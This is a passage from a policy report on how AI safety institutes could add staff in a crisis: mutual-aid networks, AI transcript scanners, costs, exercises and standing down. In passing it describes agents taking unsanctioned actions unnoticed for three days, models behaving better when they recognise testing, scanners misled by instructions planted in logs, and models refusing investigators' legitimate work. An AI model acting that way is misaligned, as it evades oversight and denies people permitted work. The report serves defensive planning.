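The two totals count different things, since a mission is a whole team and a GOARN deployment is usually one person. The difference is still large, mostly because outbreaks are far more common than radiation accidents. GOARN's simpler terms probably help too. Its experts sign a GOARN contract with a nominal value of one dollar, and the host country does not have to agree a price with their home country.

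RANET has not always been quick. After the explosion in Beirut's port on 4 August 2020, Lebanon asked the IAEA to check for radiation. Four experts from Denmark and France and four IAEA staff arrived more than a month after the blast, according to the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response*. Lebanese scientists had already found nothing unusual, and the visitors confirmed it. An AI institute could also offer a useful second opinion like this, but it would not serve as an emergency response.

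Japan did not ask for help under the treaty after the Fukushima accident in 2011, so RANET was not used in its biggest test. Countries with many experts of their own may be reluctant to call in foreign ones during a national disaster, and the British and American governments could easily react the same way.

Remote collaboration has a better record. In March 2003 the WHO asked 11 laboratories in nine countries to look for the cause of SARS, a new and deadly lung disease. They compared results every day by phone and on a secure website, and within a month they had identified a new coronavirus. AI institutes could work this way more easily than the virologists, who had to ship samples.

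Sharing experts is difficult when every country needs help at once, as during COVID-19. *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network deployments during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that 72 experts were sent to 12 countries and areas in the Western Pacific between January 2020 and May 2023. They spent 4,558 days in the field, or fewer than four people across the region on an average day. Closed borders explain some of this, and they would not stop AI experts from reading logs remotely. But the lenders also had their own epidemics to deal with.

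### A few allies or the whole network

Britain could start with its closest partners, Australia, Canada and the US. The four countries already share intelligence, so they have secure channels and ways of handling each other's secrets. In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to work together and jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Four institutes can also settle terms faster than ten, and a developer is more likely to approve access for four.

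A group of four would depend heavily on CAISSI, the partner whose freedom to cooperate is now least certain. It would also lose most of the network's languages and the EU's legal power to demand documents from developers. Governments outside the group might hear about a dangerous model days late, while their citizens were using it.

Members can have both arrangements. RANET leaves countries' existing agreements with each other in place, and an AI network could do the same. The four allies would handle classified cases and unreleased models, while all ten members would share tests, translators and help with open-weight models, where little is secret. AISI should probably start with the sharing among all ten, since it coordinates the network and doesn't need developers' permission to share its own tests. It could then add a tier for secret work with whichever allies are ready, without waiting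 for the US government.

### Terms of a mutual-aid agreement

Most of these terms have a precedent in one of the two older networks, though the time limits are only suggestions:

- Each institute names a contact whom partners can reach day and night, and someone rings the number every few months to check.
- A shared register lists skills, languages, clearances and available tests. Members update it every six months, since AI skills date faster than nuclear ones.
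- A request fits on one page and begins with the decision that the work must inform. France's institute recommends starting there whenever time and staff are short.
- Partners may refuse, but they answer within four hours.
- The institute that asked for help directs the work, and either side can end it at any time.
- The lender keeps paying salaries, and the borrower pays for travel and lodging.
- The agreement names who insures borrowed staff and who defends them if their advice turns out to be wrong.
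- Borrowed staff may not pass what they learn to their own country's regulators, spies or companies, except to warn of a serious danger.
- Each institute asks developers now to approve named partners as readers of their logs.
- The team writes a short report within a week of finishing and a full one within 60 days. The agreement settles beforehand who may publish them.

Developers' approval will take the longest to get, and when a model is closed, the other approvals are of limited use without it. AISI could ask developers for approval whenever it renews an access agreement.

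Members should also practise asking for help. The IAEA's *EPR Insights* (2020) describes a three-day exercise the agency held in March 2020, in which 17 countries requested assistance and 18 offered it, with many of the staff working from home because of the pandemic. The AI network could run a similar exercise using an open-weight model with a planted fault. One institute would request help on a Friday afternoon, and the others would find out whether their contacts answer, whether the borrowed tests run, and how much of the night the team in Singapore can cover.

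## Using AI tools to do more with the same staff

AISI can't count on a partner in Singapore or Ottawa being free to help, so it also needs to get more work out of its current staff. AISI and CAISSI both use AI models to read their test records, and a model can start on a new batch within minutes. However, the institutes may have to investigate the companies that sell the best tools.

### Which jobs AI can take over

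| Job | What AI can do now | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Write the test code and run it | Choose what to measure and explain the result |
| Reading transcripts | Flag the passages that matter | Define what counts and check a sample |
| Sorting incident reports | Group duplicates and suggest an order | Confirm the urgent ones and look for missed ones |
| Searching server logs | Find unusual events and build a timeline | Obtain the logs and judge the cause |
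| Drafting briefings | Turn notes into a first draft | Check each fact and answer questions |

Inspect, AISI's free testing software, has a companion library of more than 200 ready-made tests, so staff can start examining a suspect model on the day they get access to it. Outside evaluators also use Inspect. According to AISI, Apollo Research, a group that tests frontier models, replaced its own system with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR has built its testing platform on it. If these groups sent tests and results to AISI in a crisis, its staff could open them immediately.

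Ready-made tests cover only problems that someone has already thought to test for. If hospitals report that an AI agent is deleting their backups, someone has to write a test in which the agent has the opportunity to do so. An AI coding tool could probably write most of the code, but a person has to decide whether the simulated hospital is realistic enough.

Running even a hard test can be very cheap. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, simulates a well-secured company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI announced on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. At IFP's rate, a specialist who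 works 33 productive hours a week costs about $204 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost less than an hour of one specialist's time.

Building the test cost far more than running it. Experts spent five months building the range, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). If three people had worked on it throughout, their time would have cost about $440,000 at IFP's rate, more than 200 times the cost of 12 runs at the median price. The results also needed careful explanation. Zorz lists several caveats from AISI's technical report, including that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended and that there were no human defenders. A minister who heard only that the models succeeded every time could overestimate the danger to a company with a good security team.

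### Reading thousands of transcripts

A transcript is the full record of what a model was told, what it wrote and which tools it used. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 hacking tasks. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. If a novel takes six hours to read, one person would need about three and a half working years to read a thousand transcripts of that length.

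AISI therefore worked with the software company Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, which runs "scanners" over thousands of transcripts at once. A scanner can be a search for certain words or an AI model with instructions on what to look for. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains that the US centre's staff helped shape Scout's features. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lists several other companies' log formats that the software can read. That should help in a crisis, when most logs will come from an affected company rather than AISI's own tests.

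Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe an example in which some models did unexpectedly badly on a hacking test. The researchers read a few transcripts themselves and saw that the models sometimes refused to continue. They first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed refusals that were phrased differently. They then defined four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and had an AI scanner sort ten transcripts, then ten more.

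In early runs, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it. The researchers rewrote the instructions, then compared the scanner's answers with a person's. Other scanners have reported things that were clearly not in a transcript. Dubois and colleagues recommend making a scanner cite the relevant lines, which reduces such errors and lets a person check its findings quickly. The same rule would suit AI-drafted briefings, where every factual sentence could cite a log entry or an official's note.

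The US centre CAISI recommends in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* starting with "overzealous" scanners that flag too much, because people can discard false alarms but will never see what a scanner misses. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain serious misbehaviour. A loose scanner catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so people read 1,085 transcripts. A strict scanner catches only 70 and wrongly flags 1%, so people read 169. The loose scanner still removes almost nine-tenths of the reading and finds 25 more serious cases than the strict one.

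Checking what the scanner missed is harder. The loose scanner leaves 8,915 transcripts unflagged. If staff read 300 of these at random and find nothing serious, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are serious, but that could still mean almost 90 missed cases. To be equally confident that the scanner missed fewer than ten, they would have to read about 2,700. An institute should therefore tell ministers how many unflagged transcripts its staff read, as well as what they found.

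Neither institute appears to have published how many hours these tools save. The best public evidence on accuracy is the international network's third joint test, in which AI graders often disagreed with people. Those graders had to judge safety in several languages, so a scanner looking for plain refusals in English would probably do better. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists a statistical method AISI developed for measuring how reliable an AI grader is, which it could apply to its own scanners.

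### Why the whole job speeds up less than its parts

If AI makes 60% of an investigation ten times faster and leaves the other 40% unchanged, the whole investigation runs about 2.2 times faster:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 10) = 1 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 2.2

If AI instantly did the tasks that take up 60% of an investigation's time, and the other 40% took as long as before, the investigation would run only 2.5 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The unchanged 40% might include phone calls with the developer, legal advice, and meetings about whether to shut a system down.

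People also have to check what the tools produce. The last column of the table assumes that checking takes a fifth of the time the work used to take.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Ten times faster | Instant | Ten times faster, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10.0 | 2.7 |

At 1.7 times their normal speed, CAISSI's seven available technical staff could do the work of about 12, the equivalent of adding five people who need no passes or clearances. This would also cut the backlog of cases waiting for an analyst. Keeping one post filled day and night would still take five people, since somebody has to be there. A model could watch a quiet system overnight and wake an on-call specialist, but managers shouldn't rely on this completely. In July, AISI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until three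 days after its agents had begun taking unsanctioned actions.

### What happened when programmers used AI

Researchers have measured these effects better in software companies than in government. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 code changes a month, up from 21.2, and the share that the company later reversed had not risen.

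AI may not have caused all of the doubling. He et al. cautiously estimate that developers' own use of the tools raised their output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase came to everyone at the same time, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of better AI models from that of other changes at the company. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was small and statistically uncertain. An institute investigating an unfamiliar hospital or power company may see a similarly small gain.

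The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The drop in human review seems to have done the company no obvious harm, but a software company can reverse a bad change the next day. An institute that wrongly tells a minister that a hospital system is safe may not be able to correct the mistake before it does harm, so it can't save time by reviewing less.

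*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared the effects of AI tools on coding activity and software output, using data on more than 100,000 developers. The tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of finished releases by 30%. The 180% figure includes the effect of fully autonomous agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases, because the agents can't publish software themselves. Without them, coding activity rose by 140%, still far more than releases did.

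In terms of Amdahl's law, it is as if the tools sped up only about 40% of the work of releasing software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and deciding what is ready to publish. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort at these stages, so producing more code adds little unless people also have more time to handle it. AISI's closest equivalent to a release is a finding that a minister can act on. If AI doubles the number of draft findings but the same two senior people have to approve them, most of the drafts will wait for approval.

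Both studies use data from before the summer of 2026, and the models have improved a lot since then. A model that can work unaided for 15 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, can take over whole jobs that people used to do in stages. This raises the share of work that AI speeds up, which the table suggests will help more than making the tools faster. Demirer told Eastwood that managers should look for where people spend too much of their time. An institute might then move experienced testers to checking and approval and leave more of the test-writing to AI.

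### When the tool or its supplier is under suspicion

An AI institute can't assume that its AI tools are unrelated to the fault it is investigating, as a software company usually can. The fault may be in the model its staff use every day, or in one that the same company trained on much of the same data. Dubois and colleagues warn that AI graders are sometimes biased towards their own outputs or those of similar models. A grader could also share the flaw of the model under investigation and fail to detect it.

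Finding out which models are involved may take time. While assessing the hacking ability of its forthcoming Astra model, OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in exploiting Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. An institute would want the same assurance about every tool it was using, but at first it might have only the developer's word.

An attacker could also mislead a scanner by planting instructions in a log, since scanners already sometimes follow tasks in transcripts by accident. Staff should keep scanners away from live systems and the open internet, so that a misled scanner can do nothing worse than produce a bad report.

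Suppliers' safety rules may hinder investigators even when the supplier wants to help. In AISI's study of hacking transcripts, one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy detector in 30%. Those agents were attempting attacks, but the logs of a real attack contain much of the same material. Suppliers have since made their models stricter. In tests that tried to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, and an investigator who opens a new account during a crisis and uploads malware could easily be mistaken for a higher-risk user.

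Governments can cut off access too, as with the federal ban on Anthropic's technology, and so can the companies. A supplier under investigation might have a legitimate reason to switch off its model, such as stopping the harm, but this would also take away the investigators' tool. The supplier might also be able to see the investigators' questions and learn what they suspected. Using a rival's model would avoid both problems, but the company under investigation may object to a competitor's servers holding its logs, just as it would object to a competitor's engineer reading them.

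Using several tools helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two scanners each miss ten of the 100 serious cases. If their errors are independent, only about one case will get past both. If they miss the same ten cases, all ten will get past both, and the scanners' agreement will make staff more confident than they should be. The two AI graders in the network's joint test, for example, made the same mistake about the stolen accounts.

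Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and may behave better when they do. Faster testing doesn't solve this, because a model may pass every additional test for the same reason. Scout includes a scanner that looks for signs of this recognition, described in AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, but those signs may not appear in the transcript. Records of what the model did for real customers are better evidence where the institute can get them.

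### Preparing the tools

An institute should have tools from at least two suppliers ready to use, plus an open-weight model on its own machines. Its agreement with each supplier should cover which accounts may handle dangerous material, how long the supplier keeps the institute's questions, and how much notice the supplier must give before withdrawing access. AISI already has software that manages its staff's calls to different suppliers, and it can run the largest open-weight models on supercomputers if it has reserved the chips.

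A local model keeps working if a supplier withdraws, and nobody outside the institute sees the logs. It would probably be a few months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, but reading logs is usually easier than breaking into a network. The two recent open models in AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese. CAISSI would have to check such a model for backdoors before using it, and would want an alternative for cases where China was a suspect.

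Staff also need to use the tools in their ordinary work. In He and colleagues' study, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by only about 12%, and most of the gain came with continued use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, though this may be because productive people use the tools more. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool. Spending the same on each of CAISSI's 26 or so technical staff would come to about $267,000 a year, or 2.7% of its appropriation.

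Managers should decide before a crisis what the institute may send out without a human check. A list of duplicate reports could probably go out unchecked, but a statement about what caused an incident or how many people it affected should not. For everything else, reviewers should grade a sample without seeing the scanner's answers, and the sample should include some transcripts that the scanner did not flag. CAISSI stores its reviewers' judgements to reuse when testing the next scanner.

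The logs of AISI's July incident would suit a trial of these tools, because staff already know which runs contain unsanctioned actions. They could count how many of these actions each tool finds and how many false alarms it raises. To measure how many hours the tools save, AISI could have one group work with them and another without. It should repeat the trial whenever a supplier replaces a model, because instructions that work well with one version may fail with the next. In one trial, the organisers could cut off access to the main supplier without warning and time how long staff take to switch to the local model.

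## Comparing the options and testing them before a crisis

An institute would have to combine several ways of adding capacity in a crisis, because no single one provides everything it would need. AI tools can start work within minutes but can't take responsibility for a finding. A reserve corps can supply dozens of people if their employers release them. The institute can find out whether a combination works only by trying it.

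### Seven options compared

The marks below assume that the institute has prepared every option except emergency hiring as well as it reasonably can. The dollar figures are rough estimates based on US costs.

| Option | Time to first useful work | Yearly cost | Cost when used | Access to secrets | Independence from developers | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing team | Hours | High: $2.1 million for six people | Low | Good | Good | Poor |
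| Emergency hiring | Weeks to months | Almost none | Medium: about $1,590 a day each | Poor at first | Varies by person | Fair |
| Advance contracts | A day to two months | Low to medium | High: commercial rates | Good if cleared beforehand | Varies by firm | Fair |
| Reserve corps | Days | Medium: about $22,000 a member | Medium: about $1,590 a day each | Good once cleared | Mixed | Good |
| Laboratories and universities | Days | Low | High: about $42,000 a month per laboratory scientist | Good at laboratories, poor at universities | Mostly good | Fair |
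| Foreign partners | Hours for advice, days for people | Very low | Low | Poor | Good | Poor if every country needs help |
| AI tools | Minutes | Low: about $267,000 for CAISSI | Low | Only on the institute's own machines | Poor, except for open-weight models | Good for reading, poor for judgement |

How quickly each option adds staff depends mostly on how much paperwork is already finished. The standing team is quick because its members have passes, accounts and tools, and a reservist with all three is almost as quick. Emergency hiring is slowest, but an institute should still start it on the first day. Crises usually last far longer than officials expect, according to the Institute for Government's *Policy making in a crisis*, so new hires who arrive in the third month may be able to relieve an exhausted first team.

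The standing team is weak only on cost and growth, so it is the natural centre of any combination. Partner agreements, laboratory agreements and AI tools cost little and can come next. Reserves and contracts cost more, and a small institute can't use many of the people they provide until it has someone to direct them.

Independence is harder to score because it depends on the emergency. A reserve made up largely of one developer's engineers would be independent enough in most emergencies, but not in one that developer caused.

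### What an available expert costs

One hundred more permanent experts would cost $35 million a year at IFP's rate of $350,000 each, or about $1,590 a day over 220 working days. An institute could instead enrol 400 reservists, pay each for ten training days a year, and have six permanent staff run the programme. This example assumes that a $5,000 security clearance lasts five years.

Yearly cost = (400 × 10 × $1,590) + (400 × $5,000 ÷ 5) + (6 × $350,000) ≈ $8.9 million

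Training accounts for $6.4 million of this, administration for $2.1 million and vetting for $0.4 million. Value for money depends on how many people turn up.

| Turnout | People from a reserve of 400 | Yearly cost per available expert | Reservists needed to supply 100 people | Yearly cost of that reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | $221,500 | 1,000 | $22.2 million |
| 25% | 100 | $88,600 | 400 | $8.9 million |
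| 50% | 200 | $44,300 | 200 | $4.4 million |

On these assumptions, the reserve is cheaper per available expert as long as more than about 6% of its members turn up. A reasonable middle guess is that a quarter would, which is close to the 24% implied by the earlier estimate of 104 reservists for 25 places.

The comparison makes the reserve look better than it is in one way, because permanent experts also work for the other 210 or so days of the year. An institute that needs more routine testing should hire permanent staff. Calling in 100 people from the reserve for 60 days would add about $9.5 million, bringing the total for that year to $18.4 million. The reserve would cost as much as the permanent staff if those people worked about 164 days, but a Special Government Employee is expected to serve no more than 130.

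The bigger danger is that employers all refuse to release their staff at once. If each of the 400 members had an independent one-in-four chance of coming, the institute could be 95% confident of getting between 83 and 117 people. But a fault in a widely used model would affect many employers on the same day. If 300 members worked for AI companies that all kept their staff, and a quarter of the other 100 came, the institute would get only 25 people. Each would cost about $354,000, slightly more than a permanent expert, whom no other employer could call away.

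### How many newcomers an institute can direct

American emergency services usually plan on one supervisor for about every five people. There seems to be no equivalent figure for AI investigations. A newcomer's mistakes may be harder to spot in these investigations, so one supervisor for every three people might be safer in the first week.

CAISSI would have about seven technical staff free in a crisis. If two of them kept investigating, the other five could take shifts so that one supervisor was always on duty. Each supervisor could direct five newcomers, for a total of 25 across all shifts, or 15 at the stricter ratio of three newcomers per supervisor. AISI would have about 28 staff free. If 20 of them supervised, they could direct 100 newcomers, or 60 at the stricter ratio.

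If 100 experts arrived at CAISSI, which can direct only 25, the other 75 would have nobody to report to, at a cost of about $119,000 a day. A government can approve emergency money within days, but it can't produce a supervisor who already knows the institute's tests and computer systems. CAISSI also doesn't need 400 reservists, because at 25% turnout, 100 members would supply the 25 people it can direct, for about $2.2 million a year. Cutting the paid training from ten days to four would reduce that to about $1.3 million, but members would forget more between exercises.

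An institute can raise the limit by taking other work away from its supervisors. Civil Service World's *'Significant overhaul is needed'* describes a review of crisis management at the centre of British government, which criticised departments for using subject specialists on tasks common to all crises. AISI could borrow people for many of those tasks. For example, the Government Communication Service keeps a network of 100 trained communicators who can join central teams in serious emergencies, so AISI's evaluators should not have to answer journalists.

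Reservists who have attended several exercises could also lead small groups of newcomers. Hiring one contractor to check another's work would help less because, according to the Institute for Law & AI, American agencies have to monitor such checks closely themselves.

### AI crisis exercises in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented American exercise dealt with AI agents outside anyone's control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that RAND ran over two months from spring 2025. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the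 world.

The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise against it, but if the culprit was a rogue agent, they wanted China's help to shut down networks. They could not easily do both, so they asked for a way to analyse AI models quickly and trace an attack to its source. They were unsure whether the government should build this capability or rely on AI companies. They also thought the United States had no worked-out plan for finding compromised systems and switching them off.

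This is useful evidence in favor of surge capacity, but RAND designed the scenario around an attack that nobody could attribute, which made a demand for faster analysis likely. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and in one session nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France reached a similar conclusion from a different scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions developed by RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. Then a rival developer released an equally capable open-weight model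 with few safeguards, and the government lost its influence over FlowGPT's developer.

Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They couldn't assess the model independently, so they had to rely on its developer's account. They also found that international negotiations moved too slowly to help. An institute could fix the first problem with little effort by agreeing with ministers on two or three triggers, such as an agent that its developer can't stop within an hour.

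Other exercises covered different dangers. After an exercise on AI and biology, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) listed better biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities the government might need. *Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes a simulation at a Washington symposium in April 2025. In July 2026, members of Congress played through a crisis over Taiwan that included AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

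More exercises are planned. In October the G7 finance ministers approved tabletop drills on AI risks to the financial system, but EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported that officials had not set a date. Britain's plans are less clear. When asked in Parliament how departments coordinate preparations for losing control of an AI system, the minister described AISI's research and grants but did not mention any exercise (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

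These exercises mostly tested how decision-makers think. An institute also needs to know whether its experts will arrive, their passwords will work, and the developer will answer the phone.

### Testing people, models and chips

An exercise needs a measurable objective. The Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) gives the example of running a national crisis centre at full capacity for 48 hours. An AI institute could pass that test and still run out of people in the second week. With eight-hour shifts, 15 people could keep five posts filled round the clock for two days, but a lasting rota needs about 25. The exercise should therefore also require the institute to produce a rota for the second week, with a name against every shift.

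An unannounced call-out should require reservists to complete a task as well as reply. Each could log in, open a short set of old records and find a planted fault by the end of the next day. The institute should also ask employers whom they would release if their own systems had the same fault. Turnout for a drill on an ordinary day may be 50%, but the employers' answers would give a better estimate of turnout in a real emergency.

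To test model access, the institute can open an ordinary customer account with a developer and run a harmless AI agent on it. Some weeks later, it asks the developer for emergency access to the model and for that account's logs. Since its staff know exactly what the agent did, they can tell whether the logs are complete. The institute should measure the time from its request until someone has run the first test and read the first log, because investigators can't start work with only a prompt reply from the developer's lawyers.

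As a trial, an institute could request 12 chips on a Friday evening, about enough to reproduce a fairly common fault in three days. It would measure the time from the request to the model's first answer on the borrowed machine.

Finance officials need to rehearse too. Under the Cabinet Office's *Amber Book*, the British government's crisis manual, departments must get the Treasury's agreement before committing money to anything "novel, contentious or repercussive", which covers much emergency spending. AISI could send the Treasury a draft request to fund outside experts for 60 days and find out what is missing.

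A tabletop exercise is best for testing decisions rather than speed, such as what to do when two ministers ask for the same team, or when a developer offers its engineers only if a rival's engineers leave. The people who would make those decisions in a crisis should play themselves.

### Early signs of failure

The thresholds below are starting points, which an institute should replace once it has results of its own.

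| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Reservists who finish a task by the day after a no-notice call | Fewer than a quarter |
| Employers who have confirmed their release terms in the past six months | Fewer than four in five |
| Round-the-clock posts with five trained people named | Any post with fewer |
| Time from asking a developer for access to running the first test | More than 24 hours |
| Time from requesting chips to the model's first answer | More than 12 hours |
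| Supervisor's time spent on newcomers' accounts, passes and briefings, in a crisis | More than two hours a day |
| Cases waiting for an analyst, in a crisis | Rising for three days in a row |
| Lessons from the last exercise with no owner or deadline | Any that are over a month old |

The list of standby experts should record when each person last had access to classified information, as well as whether they hold a clearance. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an American contractor needs a new clearance after more than 24 months without such access. An expert who never attends a classified exercise could therefore still be on the list but unable to read the classified evidence.

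During a crisis, the time spent on supervision is probably the most useful figure to watch. If it rises, the institute should take in no new people for a few days, even if ministers offer more.

### Standing down

The official who calls in outside experts should decide on the same day what conditions must be met before they leave. One reasonable rule is to wait until there has been no new harm for a week and the permanent staff can finish each day's new cases themselves. The experts can then leave in stages, starting with those whose posts no longer need anyone at night.

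An administrator should close each person's access on the day they leave. This is much easier if someone has kept a single list, from the start, of the building passes, accounts, models, logs and chips each person can use. Leftover accounts are a danger, as AISI's July incident showed. Reservists should lose access to the case but keep their clearances, so the institute can call them again.

Governments often neglect the handover to normal work. The Institute for Government gives the example of Britain's scheme for housing Ukrainian refugees, which started in 2022 without a plan for people whose placements ended. Similarly, an AI institute might tell hospitals to switch to manual controls and then send home the only people who know when it is safe to switch back. Every temporary instruction needs an expiry date and a permanent member of staff responsible for it.

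Permanent staff need time off before they return to the routine testing they had put aside. The Institute for Government found that working at crisis pace for too long lowers morale and leads people to leave. The AI institute would lose its most experienced supervisors first. Finance staff also have to settle the bills and repay any advance from the Treasury's contingencies fund.

The institute should collect lessons before the outsiders leave, because few of them will answer a questionnaire two months later. An hour with each group is enough to list what delayed them. The institute should then give each lesson an owner and a deadline, and record it on a shared system. Cabinet Office guidance (2024) encourages public bodies to use such systems. For example, if reservists waited two days for passwords, the next no-notice call should include issuing new passwords.
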